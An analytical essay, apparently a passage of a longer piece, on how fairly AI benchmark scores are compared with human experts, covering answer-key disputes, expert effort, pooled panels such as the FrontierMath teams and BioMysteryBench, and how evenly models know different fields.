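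Because of such disagreements, an audit's error rate depends on how the auditors count objections. Humanity's Last Exam reports that experts disputed 18% of a set of health-related questions by one way of counting and 25% by another. If three competent reviewers each objected independently to one sound question in ten, an audit that rejected a question after a single objection would reject 27% of the sound questions, while one that required two objections would reject about 3%.

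Disagreement also limits how high any specialist can score. Suppose that two equally good virologists give the same answer to only 40% of questions. If one of them writes the answer key, the other will score 40%, however experienced they are. A few virologists had agreed on each answer in the virology test, so its key should be more reliable than one person's opinion. But the 22.1% would be much easier to interpret alongside the share of questions on which two virologists with the same specialty gave the same answer without conferring.

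Test makers can drop the disputed questions, as the makers of the Swiss survey on acute cor pulmonale did, which raises the experts' scores. Or they can keep the questions and count a panel's answer as correct, which penalises a specialist who disagrees for good reasons. Neither choice is obviously right, and people often want a specialist most for the difficult cases.

The most serious doubt about the answer key is still the sceptic's suspicion that models guess the consensus better than they fix experiments. An audit that polls more experts could not remove this doubt, because it would only measure the consensus again.

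### Time, effort and the choice of experts

Strict marking and errors in the answer key affect both people's and models' scores, so they are less likely to reverse a ranking of the two than boredom, haste and poor recruitment, which affect only people's scores.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* bases much of its guidance on 2025 work by Wei and colleagues on how to run human baselines. The common faults it draws from that work and related studies include samples too small to give a stable average, and claims that a model is above the human average with no definition of how expert the humans were. Researchers also shorten tests for people to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare, and give people tests better suited to a model than to a person. Wei and colleagues advise researchers to calculate in advance how many participants they need.

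*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how much time experts had, how much they used, what tools they could use and how they were paid. It warns that poorly motivated experts will produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Developers may spend weeks finding the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance, but an expert who gets one attempt at an unfamiliar format has had no such help.

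Companies have been slow to provide these details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on three leading models from spring 2025 with the standard. All three reports included several of the recommended details, but they covered many inconsistently and all lacked a few.

Researchers also disagree about what a fair test would be. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that people and models should work under the same conditions, with identical instructions, answer formats and tools. But a model has already trained on a large part of the scientific literature, while a virologist may last have read about a method three years ago. *TasteVal* gave its experts paid reading time to make up for this. They learned only roughly what their problem would be before they began, and then had the same time limit and computing budget as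 the AI systems. The same AI program wrote the code for everyone, so researchers did not lose marks for being slow at programming. Identical conditions are right for finding out who does better in a quick consultation, but experts need time to prepare if the test is meant to show what they can do when the answer matters.

With more time, the virologists would have had to double their average score on the virology test to match o3, and triple it to match Grok 4.6. They could already search the internet. Web access did little for the outsiders who took GPQA, but they are a poor guide to specialists, who know much better what to look for. It would be easy to test the effect of more time by paying some virologists to spend a full day on a few questions each. Until somebody does, the possibility that they would score higher with more effort remains one of the better reasons to doubt the size of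 the gap.

Recruitment is less likely to explain the result. SecureBio accepted virologists with as little as one year of graduate research, and a panel of senior scientists might have done better. In 2025 some of the virologists outscored o3, so a stricter choice of participants could have reversed the ranking. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had outscored every one of them, so the experts could come out ahead only if the panel included virologists better than any SecureBio had tested.

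Small samples create noise, but not enough to explain the gap. Suppose that 30 virologists each answered 15 questions and all had a true score of 22%. Luck would typically move one person's score by about 11 points but the average by only about two. The luckiest of the 30 would probably score around 45%. Some of the spread among the real virologists may therefore be luck. Luck also explains how an expert who answered only two questions could stay ahead of GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio, since someone who knows three answers in ten will get two out of two about one time in eleven. Outscoring every expert is harder for a model when each expert answers only a few questions, because the model has to beat the lucky ones too.

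## One specialist or a pool of specialists as the comparison

GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who took SecureBio's test, but each virologist was scored individually. People with a hard problem seldom ask only one person. A hospital with a puzzling patient may call in more than one department. If a model has absorbed what many specialists wrote, as SecureBio's "wisdom of the crowd" interpretation supposes, a group of specialists may be a fairer comparison.

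A group's score depends heavily on the rule for combining its members' answers. The average score describes a typical member. A majority vote earns credit only when more than half of the members are right. The pooled score is the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly. In a 2025 mathematics competition, a model scored above the human teams' average but below their pooled score.

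### Eight teams of mathematicians

The competition used problems from FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presented the set as a comparison between AI and the whole mathematics community. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop it, and the best models of the time solved less than 2% of the problems. Individual mathematicians struggled too. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, looked at some of the research-level problems and said they were outside his area and he had no idea how to solve them.

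Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, held the competition at MIT to find out how well people could do. About 40 people took part, roughly half of them exceptional undergraduates and the rest mathematicians with more specialised training. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could write code and search the internet but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside their team.

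Epoch wanted to test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, so it chose problems that needed less background or suited the participants. Seven were general problems that a good undergraduate could solve, and the other 16 were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Advanced problems earned double points, and teams got a bonus for each area in which they solved a problem, which encouraged them to spread their effort. Even so, no team had experts in all four advanced areas.

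| | Problems solved, out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% |
| Range across teams | 3 to 6 | 13% to 26% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| All eight teams pooled | 8 | 35% |

OpenAI's o4-mini led the average team by less than one problem, so Epoch reasonably calls them about equal. The pool of teams was clearly ahead of both. At least one team solved each of the five problems that o4-mini solved, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five.

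Epoch put a fair human score on these problems between 20% and 30%. It thinks the average is probably too low, because every team lacked an expert in at least one area, and that the pooled score is too high, because it gives people up to eight attempts at each problem while o4-mini had one.

Epoch estimates that humans would score 30% to 50% on the full FrontierMath benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition, compared with 40% of the benchmark, so Epoch reweighted the results by difficulty and got about 30% for the average team and 52% for the pool. Epoch rightly has doubts about this method. The same calculation gives o4-mini a score of about 37% on the full benchmark, but it actually scored 19%. If the method inflated the human scores by the same factor, the corrected range would be about 15% to 27%.

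Models have since passed all of these figures. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best FrontierMath score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The teams took the test before that update, so some of the 15 problems that no team solved may have been faulty. But the pool would have needed to solve 22 of the 23 problems to reach 94%, and faulty problems could have lowered o4-mini's score as well.

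### Shared difficulty and different specialties

The competition is still useful for finding out why a pool does better than its members. One possible reason is that different specialists know different things. If the eight teams had succeeded and failed independently of one another, each would have missed any given problem 81% of the time, and all eight would have missed it together much less often:

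Pooled score = 1 − (1 − 0.19)⁸ = 1 − 0.81⁸ ≈ 81%

The real pooled score was 35%, so the teams must have solved mostly the same problems. Together they produced about 35 correct solutions to just eight problems, so on average more than four teams solved each one. Nobody solved the other 15. A team that scored 26% had solved six of the eight, and the other seven teams together added only two.

The results look much as they would if eight of the 23 problems were within reach of a good team and the other 15 were too hard for all of the teams. If specialties had mattered most, the topologists would have solved topology problems that everyone else missed, and the number theorists would have done the same in number theory. The 35 solutions would then have been more than enough to cover all 23 problems.

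Epoch also separated out the eight problems that needed no more than an undergraduate background. The average team solved about half of these, and the pool solved six. Of the 15 problems that needed more, where specialists should have helped most, the pool solved only two. A problem's difficulty for everyone therefore mattered more than which specialists a team had.

Specialists may add more to one another in other settings, because there were few of them at MIT and they had little time. Epoch says that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours for 23 problems, which is less than an hour each. Some of the topologists might have solved another topology problem with the whole day to work on it. Pooling the teams could not make up for this, because they all had the same time limit.

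### Giving a model eight attempts

If eight teams may pool their answers, a model should be allowed eight attempts too. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports how many of the benchmark's problems GPT-5 solved at least once in 32 runs. OpenAI had also run ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web, 16 times. The last column of the table shows what each pooled score would have been if the attempts had been independent and every problem equally hard.

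| | One attempt | Eight attempts pooled | Pooled score if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams, competition problems | 19% | 35% | 81% |
| GPT-5, full benchmark | 29% | 43% | 94% |
| ChatGPT Agent, full benchmark | 27% | 45% | 92% |

Every run of GPT-5 starts with the same knowledge, so its gain of 14 points comes entirely from repeated attempts. Pooling eight teams of different people produced a gain of 16 points. The two gains were measured on different problems, so the difference between them doesn't show how much specialist knowledge contributed. But their similar size supports Epoch's objection that the human pool benefited from several attempts.

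Adding different models to the pool helped only a little more. Across all runs of all models that Epoch had on file, the pooled score was 57% (165 of 290 problems). Epoch sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and each of 140 of the solved problems was solved by at least two groups. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. Epoch attributes this to web search, a tool that only ChatGPT Agent had. A new member seems to add most when it has information that the others lack, which is also the best argument for adding a specialist to a human team.

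### A panel on tropical diseases

Doctors who specialise in different diseases should differ more in what they know than the MIT teams did. In *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024) recruited seven experts, including doctors and public health researchers. Their specialties ranged from the immunology of parasites to the epidemiology of infectious diseases. Each expert read 52 patient descriptions and wrote down the most likely diagnosis for each, then answered 153 multiple-choice questions. They could not look anything up.

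Asiedu and colleagues took the five highest scorers on each set of questions, combined their answers under four rules, and compared the results with those of Google's Gemini Ultra.

| Rule | Credit for the panel on each question | Short answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | One fifth for each expert who is right | Model ahead | Model ahead |
| Majority | Full credit if at least three are right | Model ahead | No significant difference |
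| Any one | Full credit if at least one is right | Experts ahead | Experts ahead |
| All | Full credit only if all five are right | Model ahead | Model ahead |

The "total" rule adds up the five experts' separate scores, so as a percentage it equals the average expert's score. Despite the rule's name, the model's win under it does not mean that the model beat the experts' combined knowledge. Under the any-one rule, which gives the pooled score, the experts won on both sets of questions.

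The experts and the model also had trouble with different diseases. Most of the experts recognised avian influenza, which the model had trouble with. The model recognised giardiasis, an intestinal infection, and river blindness, which most of the experts got wrong. A clinic that used both would have had a better chance of listing the right diagnosis than a clinic that used either alone.

The ranking is out of date, because Gemini Ultra got only 61.5% of the short-answer diagnoses right and much stronger models have come out since. Choosing the top five experts after marking their answers also made the panel look better than it was, since some of them may have been lucky. The finding that still holds is that the same answers from the same five people can beat the model's or lose to them, depending on the rule.

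### Knowing which expert to believe

Using a pooled score means assuming that someone can pick out the right answer. If five doctors suggest five different diseases, the any-one rule gives the panel full credit if one is right, even though the patient's doctor still has to decide which disease to treat.

Researchers who combine language models call a perfect chooser an "oracle". In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which studies a group of small language models, the oracle's score is the score from always choosing a model with the right answer, if there is one. Knowing each member's strengths may not get a group much closer to that score. When each question went to the model with the best record on that type of question, the group scored 76.3%, only 1.3 points more than its best member alone. Human specialists probably differ more in what they know, so a good referral should help them more.

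Voting does not need a chooser. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that, when voters judge independently, a strict majority is right more often than its individual members if each is right more than half the time, and less often if each is right less than half the time. When a question has many possible answers, a group can instead take the most common one, even if fewer than half of its members chose it. The table compares these rules for five independent experts. For the most common answer, it assumes that no two experts make the same mistake and that the group picks at random when no two members agree.

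| Each expert alone | Strict majority | Most common answer | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 7% | 39% | 71% |
| 40% | 32% | 71% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 93% | 99% |

The first row matches the average score on the Virology Capabilities Test. Five virologists who gave their most common answer would score 39%, below o3's 44% and Grok 4.6's 67%. If they could always tell which of them was right, they would score 71% and beat both models. A panel's chance against the best models therefore depends more on whether its members can recognise a right answer when one of them suggests it than on what they know.

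Both figures are optimistic. The 71% would fall if virologists find the same questions hard, as the mathematicians did. Experts with the same training also make some of the same mistakes, which would lower the 39%.

Consensus among real experts can still raise scores a lot. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that the median expert scored 57% on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, while the experts' consensus scored 80%. All the models OpenAI tested, which are now two years old, scored between the two. The 23-point gain fits SecureBio's view that each person in a field has only a small part of its practical knowledge. If the median expert had scored low mainly because of a bad answer key, consensus should have raised the score much less.

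A group can come closer to its pooled score when its members can easily check an answer. A mathematician can often follow a colleague's proof in far less time than it would take to find one. In medicine, a laboratory test may settle a disagreement between two doctors, but Asiedu and colleagues note that their experts had no such tests. A virologist with three suggested remedies for a failed experiment may have to spend weeks trying each one. The pooled score is therefore a fairly realistic standard in mathematics but a much less realistic one for laboratory experiments.

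Making the group bigger does not always help, although averaging many forecasts usually improves them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of all 274 forecasting bots trailed a team of professionals by 12.08 points per question. A team of the ten best bots trailed by only 0.26, but forming it required knowing which ten to choose.

### Questions that defeat the whole panel

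A more recent comparison comes from bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions about real datasets, such as which organ a set of cells came from or which gene had been switched off. Up to five experts attempted each question, and at least one expert answered correctly on 76 of them, a pooled score of 77%.

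Anthropic reports its models' results separately for the 76 questions that an expert had solved and the 23 that no expert had. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% on the solved questions and 23.5% on the unsolved ones. Claude Mythos Preview did best on the unsolved questions, getting 30% of them right. Anthropic concludes that its models outperform panels of five experts on some difficult tasks.

This is true, but the way Anthropic sorted the questions guarantees it. The panel's pooled score is 100% on the 76 questions it solved and zero on the other 23, so any model that answers even one of those 23 correctly will beat it there. On all 99 questions, Opus 4.6 scored about 65%, 12 points below the panel. Mythos Preview would have matched the panel overall only if it had also solved about 91% of the 76 questions. Newer models may well have exceeded that.

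The pooled score again gives the experts several attempts, while each model's score is an average over five runs. Pooling the models' runs would help them most on the difficult questions. Of the difficult questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 44% only once or twice in five attempts. A user who asked one of these questions once would probably have got a wrong answer, and a user who asked five times would have had to work out which answer to trust, like someone consulting a panel.

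The 23 remaining questions are also only the ones that this particular panel could not solve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* points out that a larger or different panel might have solved some of them.

Another way to compare a model with a panel is to see whose answers the model's answers resemble. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares how language models and experts from several specialties answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. The models' long answers overlapped more with the combined answers of three experts than with any one expert's, and no model consistently sided with a particular expert. This is consistent with the models having learned from all the specialties, but length may account for much of the resemblance, because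 the experts wrote briefly and a combined answer contains more points for a long reply to match.

### The whole profession as the pool

The largest possible panel is everyone in a field, over all the years they have worked on a problem. An open problem in mathematics is one that this panel has not yet solved. Test makers have begun to use such problems because the older kind of test no longer challenges the best models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says it is obsolete to test models in the usual way, with easily marked written questions that experts can answer in a few hours.

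*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on a selection of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The systems had a budget of $300 per problem, and the test accepted only proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. OpenAI has had more success with a much larger collection. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them in October 2026. Of those results, 63% were full solutions, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it attempted.

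Each solution here is one that no mathematician had found, so a score of 3% or 6% is more impressive than it would be on an ordinary exam. Still, a mathematician might have been able to find some of these solutions. Many specialists have tried for decades to solve some open problems, but others have had little attention, and the right specialist might have solved one of those in a month.

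## Whether models know all fields equally well

Current language models probably answer equally difficult questions somewhat more accurately in some fields than in others, and their gaps can be hard to predict. People who call experts narrow often say that models do about equally well in every field. The differences between fields do seem smaller than the drop in a specialist's accuracy outside their discipline, but few tests keep difficulty equal enough across fields to measure them.

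### Facts that appear in few documents

A model that learns from text should know most about the subjects people write about most. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this with factual questions, such as which city Dante was born in. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, here Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

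Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare facts simply because those questions are harder. They trained a smaller model twice, once on a large collection of web text and once on the same collection without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so the documents themselves had made the difference. People who were given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. This tested reading rather than memory, but it suggests that the rare questions were not difficult in themselves.

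If this is right, models should be weakest in fields where people publish little, and different models should have many of the same gaps. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections from different teams and found that the same facts tended to be common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. Collecting more web pages would therefore have done little to improve models' knowledge of obscure subjects.

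Making models larger helped, but slowly. If the 2022 trend had continued, BLOOM would have needed more than a quintillion parameters, nearly six million times as many as it had, to match people on questions about rare facts. Search looked more promising. When a simple search program added three Wikipedia paragraphs to each question, models improved most on rare facts.

Models have since become much better at recalling obscure facts without search. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions with short, exact answers, on 42 topics from law to software engineering. The best models got 39% right in November 2025. A year later, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68% in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the company had by then removed the questions that had become too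 easy. Artificial Analysis (2026) still found a strong positive relationship between size and accuracy among models that anyone can download. Kandpal and colleagues used different questions, so the rise in scores doesn't test their forecast directly, but it does suggest that rare facts were easier for models to learn than the forecast implied.

Giving models search has not removed the unevenness either. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model, like a person, has to know a field's context and acronyms to search it efficiently. *Xpertbench*, a test of professional tasks in which the leading models could use search, reports that persistent browsing sometimes brought in irrelevant material and misdirected the analysis.

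### Scores by field in 2026

ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, built *Xpertbench* from 1,346 open-ended tasks that professionals wrote from their own work. One task is to compare the finances of two American defence companies. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, usually of 15 to 40 points, and a model's score is the weighted share of points that its answer meets. A language model marks the answers, guided by an example that experts have already marked. The table shows results from April 2026 for four of the 14 models, on a sample of 245 tasks.

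| Model | Finance | Law | Education | Engineering and applied science | Humanities and social science | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | 66% | 58% | 50% | 83% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 65% | 59% | 43% | 81% | 42 points |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 74% | 65% | 55% | 45% | 80% | 35 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 54% | 52% | 37% | 69% | 32 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 66.2%, but no model led in every field. ByteDance's researchers conclude that no all-purpose expert model exists yet.

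The models look very uneven across fields. GPT-5.4 scored almost twice as high in finance as in engineering. But all 14 models did worst in engineering, and 11 did best in the humanities and social sciences. The scores don't show whether every developer's model has the same gap, as Kandpal's work would predict, or whether the engineering tasks were harder or their checklists stricter.

Differences between models within a field are easier to interpret than differences between fields, because every model faced the same tasks. They are also much smaller. The average for the top three models runs from 46% in engineering to 81% in the humanities, but in every field each of the three scores within about six points of what the field's average and the model's overall performance would predict. The largest gap is in finance, where GPT-5.4 does better than predicted and leads the next model by 11 points.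 If the sample has the same mix of fields as the full set, it contains about 44 finance tasks, so that lead is probably real, but GPT-5.4's one-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 in education is too small to be meaningful.

AA-Omniscience shows a similar division of strengths. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable model in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis charts these results, colouring the models from red to green within each field, so the best model in law is green for law even if it knows far less law than medicine. The chart is useful for choosing a model for legal work, but it doesn't show whether any single model knows all fields equally well.

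*SuperGPQA* (2025) has by far the broadest coverage, with graduate-level multiple-choice questions in 285 disciplines. These include agriculture, light industry and service trades, which other tests mostly neglect and which models might have read less about. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SuperGPQA* lists results for 49 models on its 26,529 questions, led by DeepSeek-R1 at 61.8%. LLM Stats' *SuperGPQA*, a page that collects published scores, now ranks Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus first at 71.6%. With nearly ten options per question, guessing would score little more than 10%, so models clearly know a good deal across this range. However, an overall score of 71.6% doesn't show whether a model knows every discipline about equally well or knows most of them very well and a few hardly at all.

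### Hard questions or weak knowledge

If tests differ in difficulty across fields, a model that knows those fields equally well can appear to know some better than others. The way people build these tests can also hide real gaps. Suppose a model could answer 95% of the questions a law exam might reasonably contain and 70% of those in an agriculture exam. If the test makers keep only the questions the model gets wrong, it scores zero on both exams and appears to know both fields equally well.

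Real filters are less extreme but have a similar effect. ByteDance asked its experts for tasks that current models would probably fail. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many labs to make sure the questions were hard enough, and *SuperGPQA* used language models to help filter its questions. Removing questions that have become too easy, as Artificial Analysis did in its update, lowers scores most in the fields models know best.

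Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50% on the engineering tasks and 83% on the humanities tasks. Scores from human specialists in each field would help show whether the engineering tasks were harder or the model knew less about engineering. If engineers also scored about 50% on their tasks and humanities scholars about 83% on theirs, the model would be on a par with specialists in both fields, and the 33-point gap would mostly reflect harder tasks. If both groups scored 83%, the model would have a weakness in engineering.

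A model can score higher on one test than on another yet do worse on it relative to human specialists. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA and 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it was one point behind specialists on ProtocolQA and 22 points ahead of them on the virology test.

This method only works if the specialists are equally good in every field. If a test uses law professors but first-year graduate students in biology, models will look weak in law. Even with well-matched groups, the comparison does not quite measure how much of a field a model knows. Virologists may score low because each knows only a little of the field's practical knowledge. A model could then score far above any one virologist and still have large gaps. But for someone deciding whether to ask a model or a specialist, the difference between their scores is more useful than a measure of how much of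 the field the model knows.

Few tests that cover many fields report separate human scores for each field. BrainBench reported them for five sections of neuroscience, and the models it tested outscored neuroscientists in all five. Most other direct comparisons between models and people come from medicine.

### Specialists on their own ground

Two studies each gave GPT-4 and human specialists the same 100 multiple-choice questions in a narrow medical field. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on a Highly-specialized Topic, Radiation Oncology Physics* (2023), Holmes, Liu and colleagues wrote new questions about the physics of treating cancer with radiation. For *Evaluating Multiple Large Language Models in pediatric ophthalmology* (2023), Holmes, Peng and colleagues took questions about children's eye diseases from exam question banks. Both studies ran the test on GPT-4 five times.

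| | Radiation oncology physics | Paediatric ophthalmology |
|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4 got right all five times | 67% | 45% |
| Questions GPT-4 got wrong all five times | 14% | 37% |
| Specialists | 9 medical physicists | 2 attending physicians |
| Higher average score | GPT-4 | Specialists |

GPT-4 did better in radiation physics both in absolute terms and relative to specialists, so harder questions alone are an unlikely explanation for the difference. The evidence is thin, because two eye doctors are very few and five of the nine physicists were residents or research fellows. (The ophthalmology team itself calls GPT-4 and the attending physicians comparable.)

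The physics team chose radiation physics because little exam material on it exists. Only 162 medical graduates applied for US training posts in radiation oncology in 2022, while over 144,000 people took the Advanced Placement physics exam. GPT-4 still scored higher than the average physicist. An obscure field can include well-known facts, and radiation physics has a lot in common with the rest of physics.

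The physicists kept a lead on the 17 questions that required a calculation. But GPT-4 had to answer without showing any working, and when the researchers told it to explain before answering, its overall score rose by five points, with some of the largest gains on calculations. Part of its apparent weakness came from the test format rather than missing knowledge. Later reasoning models work through a problem before answering without being told to.

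In ophthalmology, all three models did badly on strabismus, a misalignment of the eyes, and GPT-4 scored lower than the weaker PaLM 2. The researchers suggest this topic had more diagnostic questions, which require combining several pieces of knowledge. The topic also had only ten questions, and they suspect at least one was ambiguous.

Ekingen and Ucdal (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Multimodal and Unimodal Large Language Models*, tested nine doctors, three from each of three specialties, with 25 multiple-choice questions on aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. They also tested ChatGPT-5.2 and a system that took a majority vote among three older models.

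| | Diagnosis (8 questions) | Treatment (9 questions) | Complications (8 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 100% | 85% | 92% |
| Cardiovascular surgeons | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Emergency physicians | 92% | 93% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Three older models combined | 100% | 89% | 88% |

As one would expect of specialists, the radiologists made no mistakes on diagnosis, which is their job, and did worst on treatment, which other doctors decide. Both AI systems matched them on diagnosis. The surgeons beat both systems on complications, but on treatment they scored above the combined system and below ChatGPT-5.2.

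ChatGPT-5.2 and the combined system each made only one mistake, on the same question. It concerned a patient with a stroke and a dissection of the type that needs emergency surgery. Both systems selected the option to consider a clot-dissolving drug, a general treatment for strokes, but the correct answer was to operate first. Ekingen and Ucdal suspect that training data contains too little text about specialist guidelines that contradict general rules. If so, this is a version of Kandpal's problem that counting documents by field would miss. A model trained on many documents about strokes and dissections may still get such a question wrong because the general rule appears in them much more often than the exception.

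One question out of eight is weak evidence that surgeons know more about complications. Ekingen and Ucdal calculate that their study had only a 15% to 25% chance of detecting a real difference of ten points, and they call their non-significant results inconclusive. When they tried a second set of 15 questions, the combined system scored 100% on treatment and ChatGPT-5.2 scored 80%, reversing their order from the first set. They also date the model tests to January 2025 and the study to November 2025, which leaves some doubt about which versions they used.

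### Too few questions per specialty

Many tables that break a model's score down by specialty include too few questions per specialty to be reliable. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025), DeepSeek R1 answered 93 of 100 questions from medical licensing exams correctly. The questions were divided among 30 specialties, an average of about three each. The model scored 100% in 23 specialties, 50% in pharmacology, and 0% in physiology and neonatology.

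Physiology and neonatology had one question each, and pharmacology had two. Sixteen of the 30 specialties had three or fewer. The counts add up to 124, so some questions presumably appear under more than one specialty. The perfect scores are nearly as uninformative as the zeros. Neurology had the most questions, and the model got all 12 right, but a model with a true accuracy of 78% would do that about one time in 20. Moëll and colleagues rightly conclude that they have no convincing evidence of a weak specialty and would need much larger tests to find one.

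A test needs about 200 questions in each specialty to reliably distinguish one where a model scores 90% from one where it scores 80%. Covering 30 specialties would therefore take 6,000 questions. AA-Omniscience has that many but spreads them over 42 topics, an average of about 143 each, so luck typically moves a topic's score by about four points. Artificial Analysis has made a tenth of the questions public, about 14 per topic, and luck moves a topic's score on that set by about 13 points. Jackson and colleagues warn against relying on the public set for results by field.

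Testing many fields creates another problem, because the gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of fields even if the scores differ only by chance. *SuperGPQA* has about 93 questions for each of its 285 disciplines. A model that knew every discipline equally well and answered 70% of questions correctly would still have a gap of more than 25 points between its highest and lowest discipline scores.

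A better measure uses all the fields and subtracts the part that luck explains:

Real spread = √(observed spread² − spread due to luck²)

Spread here means the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a field's score from the average. If the scores for 285 disciplines had a spread of 8 points and luck alone would produce a spread of 5, the real spread would be √(64 − 25), or about 6 points. This calculation removes luck but not differences in difficulty, so the result would still need to be compared with human scores.

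### A specialist's peak and a model's scattered gaps

A person trained in one discipline knows much less about others. On GPQA, people with doctoral-level training scored 31 points lower outside their own discipline than in it. On the radiation physics test, six people with advanced degrees in engineering or computer science did little better than chance.

The best models in these studies score well above chance across disciplines, although an early model, Google's Bard, did hardly better than those six people on the radiation physics test. The spread of 32 to 42 points in *Xpertbench* is as large as the human drop on GPQA, but the fields in *Xpertbench* may differ a good deal in difficulty, while on GPQA people inside and outside a discipline answered questions from the same set. The real variation is much smaller if difficulty explains most of the pattern that all 14 models share, but it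 could be nearly as large as the spread in raw scores if the models all lack the same knowledge of engineering.

The limits of a person's knowledge are easier to predict than those of a language model's. A patient can guess that a radiologist is the wrong person to plan an operation. A user could not have guessed from GPT-4 itself that it was good on tumours of the eye and poor on strabismus. The amount written about a subject is some guide to how well a model knows it, but the mistake about stroke treatment concerned a narrow topic in a well-documented field.

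A second opinion also helps less with a model's gaps than with a person's. When the nine physicists decided each answer by majority vote, their score rose by 23 points and easily passed GPT-4's. A majority vote among GPT-4's five attempts added one point, because GPT-4 mostly repeated its mistakes. Asking a different model may help more, but perhaps not much if both learned from similar text.

Unpredictable gaps would do less harm if models admitted them. AA-Omniscience measures this by telling models to answer only when they are confident and subtracting wrong answers from right ones:

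Net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

Models lose no points for declining to answer. In 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about half of the whole test. Claude Fable 5.1 now gets 68% right and has a net score of 46, so it must get about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54. Artificial Analysis reports that it gives wrong answers to 11% of the questions it doesn't get right, which means it gets about 59% of the test right and 5% wrong.

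Gemini 4 Carbon therefore knows less than Claude Fable 5.1 on this test but misleads its users far less often. People working in their own field might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, since they can catch many of its mistakes. Outside their field they probably can't, so a model that admits what it doesn't know may be safer. Human specialists don't always admit this either, as with the physicians who leaned towards diagnoses from their own specialty in unfamiliar cases.

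## Whether broad knowledge carries over to specialist work

Some problems in one field have solutions in another, and a language model that knows both fields might find solutions that a specialist who knows only the first will miss. This is the main reason to expect broad knowledge to help with specialist work as well as with test questions. The main reason to doubt it is that specialists spend much of their time deciding what to try and whether to believe a result, and knowing more facts may help little with either.

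The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist a now well-known question: why had models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge not made a single new connection that led to a discovery? Patel argued that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) quotes the question along with the economist Tyler Cowen's answer. In 2023, Cowen had joked that models had made such connections but "we just haven't asked them". By February 2025, Cowen was less sure, and Patel reported that nobody had given a good answer.

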